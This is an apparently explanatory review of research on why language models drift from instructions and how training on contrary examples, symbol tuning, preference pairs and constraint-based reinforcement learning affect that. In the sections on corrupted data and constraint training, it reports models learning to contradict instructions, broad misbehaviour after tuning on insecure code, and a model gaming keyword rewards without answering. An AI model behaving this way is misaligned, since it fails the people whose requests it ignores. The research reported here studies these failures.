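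A likely reason is that models contain induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came after it. Copying gives a very confident prediction when every reply has been exactly "EU", but there is no exact text to copy when the replies are different French sentences. Camassa and Shiller offer this as one possible explanation but did not test it directly. If it is right, failures should be less common in ordinary conversations than when every reply is the same fixed phrase.

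### Reasoning and warnings

Reasoning helped a great deal in the two models that the researchers tested with and without it. Hermes-4 70B's average with fixed phrases rose from 2% to 68%, and with full responses from 4% to 60%. GPT-5.2 reached 64% with fixed phrases and 92% with full responses. (Without reasoning, its average with fixed phrases is 10% in one of the paper's tables and 17% in another, but the gain is large either way.)

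The written reasoning also shows how the remaining failures can happen. In one case, Hermes wrote that the user wanted "USA", that the earlier replies were a mistake, and that it would answer "USA" from then on. It then answered "EU", so the reasoning evidently did not determine the output. In another case, the instruction was to translate into Russian, but 43 earlier replies were in French. Hermes wrote that the user had probably meant French all along, and translated into French.

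A person who had answered in French 43 times without a complaint might also reach that second conclusion and decide that French was fine, so some of the failures at high values of N may be reasonable guesses about what the user wants. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) studies this possibility by inserting one relevant sentence after a word is redefined and examining how it changes the interpretation of the instruction. But such a guess is a poor reason to abandon the instruction after a single wrong reply when the user asked for the same answer to every question.

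Camassa and Shiller tried to remove the ambiguity by warning the model that the user had set the earlier replies in advance, that this would stop at some point, and that the model should then take care to follow the instruction. They tested six models on the "USA" instruction, and five followed it more often with the warning. Gemma-3 12B improved from 14% to 54% and Gemma-3 27B from 8% to 35%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash improved only from 7% to 11%. If the models had merely misjudged the user's wishes, a clear explanation should have helped more than this.

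The sixth model, Llama 3.3, fell from 100% to 52%. Camassa and Shiller attribute this to noise because they ran only 15 conversations for each value of N, but a 48-point drop across all values of N looks too large for that. The warning names the rival answer, which might have made the model more likely to give it, but nobody has tested this. Because of Llama's drop, the average gain over the six models was only 8 points and not statistically significant.

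Asking a model to predict its own behaviour also had mixed effects. In a separate experiment, models had to predict, before answering the next question, whether they would follow the instruction or the pattern. This raised the rate at which GPT-5.2 followed the instruction from 10% to 33% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 41% to 14%. Llama 3.3 predicted that it would follow the instruction in 14% of cases but did so in 93%, so a model's prediction of its own behaviour is not a reliable substitute for testing it.

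### Naming colours instead of reading words

The Stroop task, a classic test from psychology, combines a strong habit with a long list. The word "red" might appear in blue ink, and the right response is "blue". People are slower when word and ink disagree, but they remain accurate even on long lists. Patel, Wang and Fan (2025), in *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention*, gave the task to language models, and the journal *PNAS Nexus* published the finished study in 2026. (Suketu Patel is neither of the Patels mentioned earlier.)

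GPT-4o was right 91% of the time on lists of 5 mismatched words, 57% on lists of 10 and 15% on lists of 40, according to the Russian news site Gazeta.ru. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did well on lists of up to 20 words but fell to 24% on longer lists. The researchers think the models stop following the instruction and revert to reading the words, the behaviour their training reinforced most strongly.

heise online's *Stroop effect* supports this with a control condition, reporting that the models were completely correct when rows of the letter X replaced the colour words. They could therefore see the ink and name its colour, so the conflict caused their errors. The control serves the same purpose as the normal instruction in the IFFR.

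The same report gives a score of 0% on 40-word lists in which some words matched their ink and others did not. This score must cover only the mismatched words or count only perfect lists, because a model that just read out the list would be right wherever word and ink agreed. The result is less alarming if only perfect lists counted, since a model that names each colour correctly 95% of the time would get a whole list of 40 right only about 13% of the time. But the researchers describe models going back to reading the words, which better fits a score for individual words.

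The figures for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet don't show whether newer models have improved. The preprint appeared in March 2025, and TechRadar points out that these were no longer the leading models when the study attracted attention. Gazeta.ru lists GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 as also tested, but gives no separate scores for them.

Other work partly supports the diagnosis but does not settle the cause. De Langis et al. (2026) found that language models usually exceed normal human scores on tests of working memory, but that these high scores did not come with better performance on other tests of mental control. They suggest that models may have trouble inhibiting automatic responses, and that reasoning models often do not yet fully compensate for this. If so, the Stroop failures are probably not simply due to running out of memory for the instruction.

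Patel and colleagues go further and attribute these failures to the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. The abstract of the published paper, reprinted by Neuroscience News, states that transformers lack an explicit mechanism for the kind of control that lets people resolve such conflicts. The design may well make these failures more likely, but it can't alone explain how much models differ. Llama 3.3 and Qwen3 235B are both transformers, yet after repeated wrong replies one almost always kept to the instruction while the other almost never did. At least some of the control must therefore depend on training.

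## Training on contrary examples

If models fall back on the default answer because few of their training examples required anything else, an obvious remedy is to train them on instructions that require a different answer. This helps, but a model can learn to depart from the default in a few familiar ways without learning to follow instructions in general.

### Contrary, negative and corrupted examples

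A contrary example pairs a contrary instruction with a response that obeys it. A negative example is a response that the training marks as wrong or as worse than another. In a corrupted example, the response disobeys the instruction but the training treats it as good. The quiz question about the planet nearest the Sun, whose options are Venus, Mercury, Mars and Earth, gives an instance of each:

| Kind | Instruction | Response | Effect of training |
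|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary example | Choose the correct option | Mercury | Makes Mercury more likely |
| Contrary example | Choose a wrong option | Mars | Makes Mars more likely |
| Negative example | Choose a wrong option | Mercury, marked as worse than Mars | Makes Mercury less likely |
| Corrupted example | Choose the correct option | Mars | Makes Mars more likely |

The contrary example and the corrupted one have the same response but different instructions. A developer can therefore repair the corrupted example by rewriting its instruction to ask for a wrong option.

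### What a hundred contrary examples can teach

Suppose a developer has 10,000 quiz questions that all ask for the correct option. The rules "answer correctly" and "do what the instruction says" fit these questions equally well. If the developer adds 100 questions that ask for a wrong option, "answer correctly" fails on those 100, about 1% of the data.

Contrary questions can dominate the training loss even when they make up only about one per cent of the data. Suppose the model gives the correct option a probability of 0.99 whatever the instruction. Each ordinary question then has a loss of −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats, and all 10,000 add up to about 100. On a contrary question the wrong options share a probability of 0.01, so the loss is at least −ln 0.01, or 4.6 nats, and the 100 questions add up to at least 460. The contrary questions therefore account for more than 80% of the loss, a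 far stronger signal than in the illustration about web text.

However, the rule "if the prompt contains the word 'wrong', choose a different option" also fits all 10,100 questions. Other instructions would tell it apart from real instruction following:

| Instruction | Answer correctly | Switch if the prompt contains "wrong" | Do what the instruction says |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the correct option | Mercury | Mercury | Mercury |
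| Choose a wrong option | Mercury | Any other planet | Any other planet |
| Answer as if the question said "furthest" | Mercury | Mercury | Mars |
| Choose the right option, not a wrong one | Mercury | Any other planet | Mercury |

A model that switches at the word "wrong" would get a perfect IFFR of zero on the kind of question it trained on. Testing it on new kinds of contrary instruction would reveal this shortcut, and training on them would rule it out, though the model might then learn another. In Zhang and colleagues' string experiments, models learned the general procedure only after training on several hundred different rules.

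Researchers could test this with the tasks that Farajidizaji and Raina used. They could tune a small model to choose wrong options, then check whether it also reports the opposite sentiment and doubles its answers when asked to. *Inverse IFEval* (2025), a benchmark of counterintuitive instructions such as a strict ban on bullet points, could supply more tasks. The experiments below come close to such a test.

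### Replacing labels with arbitrary symbols

Training on examples where the default answer is useless is one way to stop a model from relying on it. Wei, Hou and colleagues did this with 22 classification datasets in *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023). They removed the instructions and replaced labels such as "positive" and "negative" with arbitrary ones like "foo" and "bar". Each prompt contained 2 to 10 labelled examples of each class, followed by a new case. With about 30,000 possible labels, the model could not memorise what "foo" meant and had to work it out from the examples in the prompt.

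The researchers applied this to Google's Flan-PaLM models, which were already instruction-tuned, and then tested them on flipped labels. In these prompts, positive film reviews are labelled "negative" and negative ones "positive", so the right label for a new positive review is "negative". The training had included no flipped labels, so this was a new kind of conflict with the default answer.

Before symbol tuning, all the models scored far below chance on flipped labels because they kept giving the true ones. Symbol tuning made them do this less often, and average accuracy rose by 26.5 points for the 8-billion-parameter model, 33.7 points for the 62-billion model and 34.0 points for the 540-billion model. On three of the datasets, the models could now follow flipped labels much better than chance, but their average accuracy across all the datasets was still not significantly better than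 random guessing.

The original PaLM models, before any instruction tuning, could also follow flipped labels to some extent, and the symbol-tuned models did about as well or better on average. So symbol tuning seems mostly to have restored an ability that instruction tuning had suppressed. It also improved accuracy on tasks other than classification, such as working out from examples that the last item of a list should be removed. The gain on these tasks was 18.2 points for the smallest model but only 3.6 for the largest.

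Wei and colleagues also mixed symbol-tuning data with ordinary instruction data. A mix with 16% symbol-tuning data was enough for much of the gain on prompts with arbitrary labels, but performance on flipped labels kept improving as that share rose. Models apparently need less contrary training to learn new labels than to override the usual meanings of familiar ones.

### Rewordings and bad examples in the prompt

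Contrastive instruction tuning sounds similar but uses no contrary instructions. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Instruction Tuning*, wanted a model to give the same answer however a user words a request. For each training example they take the model's internal representation, h, and compare it with the representations of other examples. One of these, h⁺, has a reworded instruction with the same input and answer. The rest, h⁻, have the same instruction with a different input and answer. The method adds this term to the usual next-token loss:

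$$L_{\text{ctr}}=-\ln\frac{e^{\text{sim}(h,h^+)/\tau}}{e^{\text{sim}(h,h^+)/\tau}+\sum_j e^{\text{sim}(h,h_j^-)/\tau}}$$

Here sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two representations point in the same direction, and τ is a constant set to 0.05. If the reworded example has a similarity of 0.9 and a single example with a different answer has 0.8, the loss is ln(1 + e⁻²), or about 0.13. If both have 0.9, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore pulls rewordings together and pushes examples with different answers apart.

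The researchers tuned Alpaca on 52,000 examples in this way and tested it on instructions with typos, substituted words, random strings or new phrasing. Its average accuracy was 2.5 points higher than after ordinary tuning on the same data. The test tasks had appeared in training, so only the wording was new.

The method teaches the model to ignore differences in wording that don't matter. In the quiz, it would train the model to treat "choose the correct option" and "select the right answer" alike, but not to distinguish either from "choose a wrong option". Contrary examples teach that distinction by keeping the input fixed and changing what the instruction asks for, which none of the method's contrasts does.

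Negative examples can appear in the prompt itself. The crowdsourcing instructions used in *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions* often included examples of bad responses to avoid, and models did better when the researchers left these out. *Super-NaturalInstructions* (2022), which covers more than 1,600 tasks, reports that negative examples helped a little, while explanations lowered performance.

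These small and conflicting effects are not very surprising, because a bad response in the prompt also gives the model a pattern to copy, and the model has to use the word "negative" above it as a cue to do the opposite. Preference training avoids this problem by leaving the bad response out of the prompt and directly making it less likely.

### Preference pairs that swap places

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on a better response y⁺ and a worse response y⁻ to the same instruction x. Its reward, r, is the one based on changes in log-probability from Razin and colleagues' comparison. The loss for a pair is

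$$L=-\ln\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big)$$

If the better responses are always shorter, say, a model can lower this loss by learning to be brief. Swapped pairs prevent this. Suppose one response has 20 words and another has 60. The short one is better if the instruction asks for fewer than 30 words, and the long one if it asks for more than 50. A model that ignores the instruction has the same difference in reward, d, in both cases, so its total loss is

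$$-\ln\sigma(d)-\ln\sigma(-d)$$

This loss is lowest at d = 0, where it equals 2 ln 2, the loss from random guessing. Favouring short, pleasant or likely responses can't help with such pairs, because any quality that favours a response in one pair counts against it in the other.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), a different group from the Li and colleagues who varied topics and tags, built pairs of this kind in *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following*. They had a language model change one requirement of an instruction at a time. The new requirement was stricter or looser than the old one, partly overlapped with it, or was incompatible with it, like the two word limits above. Separate programs checked each requirement.

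The researchers made 12,000 pairs from 433 of IFEval's prompts and tested the models on the other 108. They also tested them on IFBench, a newer benchmark with 58 kinds of verifiable constraint. The table compares their method with AutoIF, an earlier method that generates its own instructions and pairs responses that pass a program's check with ones that fail. Each score is the share of prompts for which the model met every requirement.

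| Model | Preference pairs | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 71.2% | 26.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AutoIF | 74.1% | 31.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Changed requirements | 90.7% | 32.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 80.6% | 22.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AutoIF | 84.3% | 35.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Changed requirements | 88.0% | 36.4% |

With Qwen, changing the requirements beat AutoIF by more than 16 points on IFEval but by less than a point on IFBench. Much of the advantage on IFEval probably came from practising the kinds of constraint that IFEval tests. Both methods improved results on IFBench, by up to 14 points with Llama, so some of the skill carried over to less familiar constraints, but training on swapped pairs helped there hardly more than training on ordinary ones.

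Leaving out the incompatible pairs reduced Qwen's IFEval score from 90.7% to 82.9%, while leaving out pairs with another type of change reduced it to between 84.3% and 85.9%. With only 108 test prompts, this is weak evidence that incompatible pairs matter most. Training increased the share of original instructions for which Qwen met every requirement from 71.2% to 90.7%, and the share of incompatible versions from 51.2% to 68.8%, so the gap between them didn't narrow.

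Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following*, change the instruction to suit the response. If the instruction asks for fewer than 200 words and the response is too long, they change the limit to at least 200 words, so the response meets it. They do this for both responses in a pair, so each is the better one under its own version of the instruction.

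Many of the rewritten instructions are probably not contrary. A model that breaks a ban on commas has usually just written normally, so an instruction to use at least one comma requires only what the model does by default. The contrary examples come from the responses that did obey the ban. The method therefore helps mainly because the two responses swap places and the better response always meets every requirement.

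On SysBench, which tests whether a model keeps to standing instructions over five turns, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's average score from 52.1% to 67.1%, compared with 62.5% for ordinary DPO. On Multi-IF, a three-turn version of IFEval, the gain was much smaller, from 66.6% to 69.2%.

Huang and colleagues found that a model learned more from pairs that differed in at least three requirements than from pairs that differed in only one, even though a single difference shows exactly which requirement mattered. With 5,000 pairs in each case, the model met 83.2% of SysBench's requirements after training on the first kind and 80.9% after training on the second.

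They suspect the cause is errors by the language model that judged the responses. If it is wrong about 1 difference in 10, it puts a pair with one difference in the wrong order 10% of the time. With three differences, it has to be wrong about at least two, which happens about 3% of the time. Programs make fewer harmful mistakes. In a check on 108 responses, Li, Sun and colleagues' programs wrongly rejected 15 good responses but accepted no bad ones. So this result may not apply when programs judge the responses.

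### Learning to disobey

Training can teach disobedience about as easily as obedience. Scaria, Kennedy and Subramani (2025), in *Sensitivity of Small Language Models to Fine-Tuning Data Contamination*, studied 23 models with 270 million to 4 billion parameters. They tuned them on 11,265 instructions and corrupted 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the responses. There were four kinds of corruption:

- letters in reverse order
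- words in reverse order
- an irrelevant response, taken from a different instruction
- a counterfactual response, which kept the requested form but contradicted the details

One instruction was to continue a customer's conversation with a support agent in a way that made it pleasant. In the counterfactual response, the customer says goodbye and refuses any help.

Nothing in the prompts indicated which responses were corrupt. When 25% of the responses were reversed, by letters or by words, the models reversed their text nearly every time, far more than the 25% expected of an ideal predictor. The models were slower to learn to give irrelevant responses, and their accuracy was still about 80% when 25% of the responses were irrelevant. When 25% were counterfactual, many models learned the pattern, and on average they followed it about 70% of the time.

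Larger models learned the counterfactual pattern more readily. Scaria and colleagues call this a "capability curse" and describe it as following harmful instructions more readily. But the instructions were harmless and the researchers had not changed them, so the models learned to disobey them. A model has to work out what a request is before it can contradict the details. The larger models' success therefore suggests that they understood the instructions better, and that a fairly small amount of training determined whether they obeyed or contradicted them.

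A developer who can't replace corrupted responses can still change the instructions paired with them. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) considers programs that pass one given test and fail on everything else. It adds an instruction to the training prompt that asks for such a program, which turns a corrupted example into a contrary one. The aim is for the model to learn to write such code only when asked.

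Another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) shows that models don't always learn this distinction. Tuning a model on insecure code can make it misbehave on quite different subjects. In the paper's experiments, mentioning "malice" in the training prompts almost completely prevented this, and mentioning "evil" was somewhat less effective. Yet after training, the prompt "You write secure code" could still bring out the misbehaviour. If the models had learned to misbehave only on request, a request for secure code should have had the opposite effect. They may instead have reacted to the prompt's resemblance to the training prompts, much like the model that switches at the word "wrong".

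*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) recommends keeping a small set of clean responses and pairing them with varied prompts that don't ask for the bad behaviour. This reduced misbehaviour on other prompts and preserved more of the desired behaviour, although the models still misbehaved when explicitly asked to.

### Costs for ordinary requests

To measure whether models give contrary answers when the prompt doesn't call for them, Jang, Ye and Seo (2022), in *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?*, negated the prompts in nine datasets, for example by asking for the incorrect answer instead of the correct one. GPT-3 mostly treated the original and negated prompts alike, so its average score over both was about 50%. They then tuned three OPT models, with up to 1.3 billion parameters, on negated prompts alone. The models improved on negated prompts but got worse on the original ones,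 and the average remained about 50%. Three 13-year-olds who did some of the same tasks scored 31.3 points higher than the best method.

This result is to be expected, because a model trained only on negated prompts can fit them equally well by following the instruction or by always answering wrongly. The experiment therefore measures the harm from leaving out ordinary examples, and provides little evidence about the effect of adding a hundred contrary examples to 10,000 ordinary ones.

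Symbol tuning also made the smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, less accurate on prompts with ordinary labels. Its accuracy fell from 63.9% to 57.6% when the prompts included instructions, and from 61.6% to 54.3% when they didn't. The larger models improved slightly on both kinds of prompt. Using only one or two datasets for symbol tuning could make models worse on prompts with ordinary labels.

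Preference training on reversed requirements seems to have done little harm to maths and programming ability. After Huang and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama this way, its score on school maths went from 87.5% to 88.1% and its score on programming from 68.3% to 68.2%. Ordinary DPO lowered the maths score to 84.3%.

Other drawbacks are still conjecture. A large model trained on a mixture of ordinary and contrary examples might give a wrong answer whenever a prompt merely mentions wrong answers, but none of these experiments tested for that. Symbol tuning might make a model worse at keeping to an instruction when earlier replies contradict it, as in Camassa and Shiller's conversations, because it trains the model to rely on the examples in the prompt. Training a model to override its defaults could also weaken defaults that a developer wants to keep, such as refusing dangerous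 requests, and tests of maths and programming would not reveal this.

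## Memorising kinds of instruction or learning to follow new ones

Training on changed requirements helped Qwen2.5-7B far more on IFEval, whose kinds of constraint it had practised, than on IFBench, whose kinds were mostly new to it. A good benchmark score can therefore reflect quite different things. Suppose a developer trains a model on the prompt "Explain why the sky is blue in fewer than 30 words" and a good response. The model might learn any of the following:

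| What the model learns | What it can then do | A request it might still fail |
|---|---|---|
| The training pair | Repeat the response when it sees the same prompt | "In under 30 words, why is the sky blue?" |
| The kind of constraint | Keep to a word limit on any topic | "Explain why the sky is blue. No two neighbouring words may start with the same letter." |
| To follow instructions in general | Meet constraints of kinds it has never practised | Only requests that need a skill it lacks |

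Testing a model on reworded prompts shows whether it has only memorised particular pairs of prompt and response. Testing it on new values, such as a limit of 35 or 300 words, shows whether it can follow word limits in general or only those it often saw in training. Testing it on constraints held out of training shows whether it can follow kinds of instruction it has never practised. In Zhang and colleagues' string experiments, models could follow new kinds of instruction once they had trained on enough different rules, but in natural language it is much harder to say what counts as a new kind.

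### Reworded prompts and new numbers

IFEval has been public since 2023, so a model might have seen its prompts in training. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write nine variants of each of the 541 prompts. Three variants reword the prompt. Three add another request, which the scoring ignores. The last three change the requirement, for example from "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words", or apply it to a different task if it has no number to change. A model gets credit for a group of prompts only if it passes every one.

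| Model | Original prompt | Original and three rewordings | Original and three with an added request | Original and three with a changed requirement or task | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 90.4% | 86.5% | 88.7% | 78.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 88.9% | 80.0% | 80.6% | 71.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.6% | 48.4% | 41.0% | 37.8% | 27.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0% | 41.4% | 33.3% | 34.2% | 22.2% |

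The strict scoring could cause much of the large drops in the last column. If GPT-5 had a 95.9% chance of passing each prompt, independently of the others, it would pass all ten only 0.959¹⁰, or about 66%, of the time. It passed all ten 78.4% of the time, because its failures tended to occur in the same groups. So the drop doesn't show that the variants were harder for GPT-5 than the originals.

The rewordings column is better evidence of whether a model memorised the prompts. GPT-5 passed the original and all three rewordings in 90.4% of groups, so it passed at least 90.4% of the rewordings. Its score on the rewordings is therefore at most 5.5 points below its score on the originals, and recalling the prompts can explain very little of its original score. By the same reasoning, it passed at least 88.7% of the prompts with a changed requirement or task. Memorisation could explain more of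 Qwen3-0.6B's score, although a weak model may also pass or fail many prompts by luck.

Small changes in a number can still affect whether a model follows an instruction. In a pilot experiment, Dong and colleagues took 48 of IFEval's prompts about length and varied the number of words from 50 to 800 in steps of 10. Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make Qwen3-8B fail many prompts, even though any response that meets the first limit also meets the second. The model could therefore meet the limit, but not reliably.

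Sampling several responses leads to a similar conclusion, that many of Qwen3-4B's failures were on requests it could sometimes carry out. When a program could pick a passing response from three attempts at each prompt, this small model passed more groups in full than Llama 3.3 70B did with one attempt.

Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, tested whether models trained on a constraint with some numbers could follow it with others. For example, they trained a model on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and tested it on limits of 1 to 20. Models trained this way consistently scored lower on IFEval than models trained on the same range as the test. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked about as well as training on the test range alone, and often better. The skill therefore does not fully carry over to unfamiliar values,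 but practising with more values helps.

### Constraints that were new to the models

Pyatkin and colleagues created IFBench because they suspected that developers were training their models on IFEval's 25 kinds of constraint. They collected constraints that users of language models had tried, and wrote others to cover skills such as counting, formatting and copying. They kept 58 that a Python program could check, and deliberately included hard ones. One requires two statements for every question, and another requires each sentence to be longer than the last by a fixed number of words.

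To build the 300 test prompts, the researchers mostly added one or two of these constraints to real user requests to a chatbot, taken from an unreleased part of the WildChat collection. People checked each combination, since a constraint on program code, for example, would make no sense in a request for a summary.

One of the 58 constraints is "No two consecutive words can share the same first letter." A minimal program to check it (not the benchmark's own) could look like this:

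```python
import re

def passes(response):
    words = re.findall(r"[a-z']+", response.lower())
    return all(a[0] != b[0] for a, b in zip(words, words[1:]))
```

The program converts the response to lower case, splits it into words and compares the first letter of each word with that of the next. The long explanation of the blue sky from the comparison of AlpacaEval and IFEval fails because it contains "through the". The short explanation, "Air scatters blue light more than red light. That scattered blue reaches your eyes from all directions," passes, even though nobody wrote it with this rule in mind.

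Longer responses are unlikely to pass by chance. If 6% of pairs of neighbouring words in ordinary prose shared a first letter, a 17-word response would pass about 37% of the time, but a 150-word response only about once in 10,000.

In 2025, models scored far lower on IFBench than on IFEval. Tülu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model from Ai2, the research institute which created IFBench, scored 82.4% on IFEval and 28.9% on IFBench. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen3-32B all scored below 50% on IFBench.

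Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to IFEval's constraints. The gap alone can't show this, because the new constraints are also harder. Most people would find it easier to leave out commas than to use only words whose lengths are prime numbers. A fairer comparison would include new constraints that are as easy as the old ones, or measure how well people do on both sets. The effects of further training better indicate how much of the gap comes from a lack of practice.

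### Practising a wider range of constraints

The researchers wrote 29 more constraints for training and combined them with IFEval's 25. They then used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For each prompt the model wrote 16 responses, and programs scored each by the constraints it met. The method, GRPO, compares each response's reward r with those of the other responses to the same prompt:

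$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes responses with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. Suppose a prompt has three constraints, and four responses meet 3, 2, 2 and 1 of them. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is about 0.71, so the values of A are 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4.

| Model before this training | IFEval before | IFEval after | IFBench before | IFBench after |
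|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, after preference training | 81.1% | 92.2% | 25.5% | 44.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 74.7% | 89.1% | 31.3% | 45.9% |
| OLMo 2 Instruct | 61.7% | 74.5% | 16.7% | 44.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base model | – | 88.2% | – | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base model | – | 87.8% | – | 53.7% |

IFBench scores rose by 15 to 28 points after training in the three models that were tested both before and after. A lack of training therefore explains part of the original gap, and training on some kinds of constraint helps with others. But the models still failed more than half of the IFBench prompts. Tülu's failures fell by more than half on IFEval, which tests constraints it had been trained on, but by only about a quarter on IFBench.

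The base models did better on IFBench than the models that had already been instruction-tuned. The base models also practised reasoning in text before answering, which may explain the difference. Pyatkin and colleagues take this result as evidence that reasoning improves generalisation.

Training on prompts with up to five or six constraints also worked better than training on prompts with up to three, even though IFEval prompts have at most three and IFBench prompts at most two. One possible reason is that a prompt provides no training signal under GRPO if all its responses get the same reward. With one hard constraint, all 16 responses may fail, but with six constraints some will probably meet more than others.

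To test the effect of variety, the researchers trained on the 29 new constraints in every run and added between 5 and 25 of IFEval's. Adding all 25 gave the best IFEval score, but the number added made less difference on IFBench. The researchers still found that training on a larger and more varied set helped with constraints unseen in training.

They also left out one category of IFEval's constraints at a time. Removing constraints on length or keywords lowered the IFEval score most, while removing those on letter case or format hardly changed it. Tülu had less room to improve on format and letter case, since it already scored 94.2% and 82.9% on them before this training, compared with 68.6% on length. Other practice may also have covered these two categories.

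The training came at a cost to the quality of the answers. One prompt asked for the most profitable price of a pot of flowers, in at least 972 words and with certain keywords in the response. The trained model repeated the keywords in bold over and over and never answered the question. Tülu's score on AlpacaEval fell from 33.5% to 21.3%. The model trained from the Qwen2.5-7B base scored only 1.1% there, yet it was among the best on IFBench. (It had never had any training in ordinary conversation.)

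Pyatkin and colleagues tried to fix this by adding a reward model, which raised the reward for responses people would probably like and lowered it for ones they wouldn't. Tülu then scored 31.6% on AlpacaEval and 86.1% on IFEval, but only about 30% on IFBench, compared with 44.6% without the reward model. The researchers call the loss in instruction following slight, which fits the IFEval score but not the IFBench one. Some of the gain on new constraints may therefore have come from neglecting the request itself, although the two runs also differed in other ways, such as the number of responses per prompt.

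### How new a new constraint is

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) sound more optimistic in *VERIF*. They trained on only five types of constraint (length, keywords, format, content and style) but report that the skill generalised to other types.

They built about 22,000 instructions with an average of 6.2 constraints each. Programs checked length, keywords and format, while QwQ-32B, a model that reasons in text before it answers, judged content and style. The reward was the average of the two results. They trained with GRPO, as Pyatkin and colleagues did.

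An earlier version of Tülu 3, with instruction tuning but no preference training, improved from 68.4% to 84.5% on IFEval. Scores rose on most of IFEval's instruction types, including ones outside the five in the training data, but gains were larger on those five. There was no clear gain on instructions about how to start or end a response. The training data contained only single-turn requests in English, yet the score on the third turn of Multi-IF, which tests several languages, rose from 40.3% to 54.0%.

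These results are consistent with those on IFBench. Both studies found that training helped with other kinds of constraint, though models did better on familiar kinds. The studies differ mainly in how closely the test resembled the models' training. The types outside VerIF's five are still IFEval types, such as rules about letter case, and many developers had already written practice data for IFEval's constraints. Pyatkin and colleagues name Tülu 3 as one project that generated data to improve precise instruction following. VerIF's training may therefore have strengthened what the model had learned earlier, even if the types were new to this stage. VerIF also reports that models scored over 20 points higher on IFEval when they had 64 attempts instead of one, so they already had considerable ability that training could bring out.

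IFBench is further from that training, but its distance varies from one constraint to another. The rule about first letters has a close relative in Pyatkin and colleagues' own training set, which says that no two adjacent words may start with consecutive letters of the alphabet. Checking the training rule instead of the test rule requires a change to only one comparison in the program:

| Rule | Comparison of neighbouring words | The short explanation of the blue sky |
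|---|---|---|
| Training: no consecutive letters of the alphabet | `ord(b[0]) - ord(a[0]) != 1` | Fails at "light more" |
| Test: no repeated first letter | `a[0] != b[0]` | Passes |

A response can meet one rule and break the other, so a model can't just reuse a memorised response. But both rules require it to track the first letters of neighbouring words, which it can practise in training. Other pairs are just as similar. For example, a training constraint requires a palindrome, and a test constraint requires at least ten. One constraint, to place a keyword at a given position in a given sentence, even appears in both lists.

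By contrast, nothing in the training list resembles the rule about words with prime lengths. Separate scores for constraints that closely resemble a training constraint and those that don't would show how far the skill generalises. Pyatkin and colleagues instead group their scores by subject. Tülu improved from 7.0% to 48.1% on constraints about words and from 13.3% to 36.7% on those about sentences, but both groups mix constraints that are more and less similar to the training ones.

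### Supervised tuning and reinforcement learning

Both of these studies used reinforcement learning (RL). In the well-known paper *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) argue that RL teaches a model rules that apply to new cases, while supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the method behind instruction tuning, leads it to memorise its examples.

In one of their two tasks, the model had to make 24 from four playing cards, using each exactly once. The training prompt included the rule that jacks, queens and kings all count as 10. The test prompt changed their values to 11, 12 and 13. With a king, a 9, a 3 and a 2, for example, the answer is 10 + 9 + 3 + 2 under the training rule and (13 − 9) × 3 × 2 under the test rule. A model that ignores the new rule will still answer 10 + 9 + 3 + 2.

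In the other task, the model had to follow directions through a city. It learned to answer with compass directions such as "north", and the test asked for "left" and "right" instead. Both tasks had a version in text and one with images. The researchers gave Llama-3.2-Vision-11B some supervised tuning first, then continued with one method or the other. These are the scores under the changed rules:

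| Task | At the start | After RL | After more supervised tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards, images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Directions, text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Directions, images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

The scores for directions count single steps, not whole routes. Supervised tuning clearly did harm here. The evidence that RL generalises is weaker, especially in the card game, where the model still failed about 85% of the time.

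In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) attribute poor generalisation to training prompts that never vary. If every training prompt says that a king counts as 10, a model can ignore that line without making any mistakes in training. The researchers showed this with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They trained models to answer with "up", "down", "left" and "right", then tested them with prompts that replaced these commands with numbers. Qwen2.5-7B solved 98% of puzzles with the usual commands and none with the numbers.

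They then kept the instruction to use numbers in the prompts but had the program accept the old commands. The model succeeded 93% of the time, so it could still solve the puzzles but was ignoring the new instruction.

To fix this, they replaced the four commands with random words in each training example and explained them in the prompt. The model could then no longer ignore that part of the prompt, much as arbitrary labels in symbol tuning stop a model from relying on familiar ones. They did something similar with the values of the cards, and also tried training on worked reasoning instead of answers alone. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

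| Training | Sokoban, usual commands | Sokoban, numbers | Face cards count as 5 | Face cards count as 11, 12 and 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, answers only | 98% | 0% | 23% | 6% |
| The same with varied prompts | 91% | 89% | 71% | 7% |
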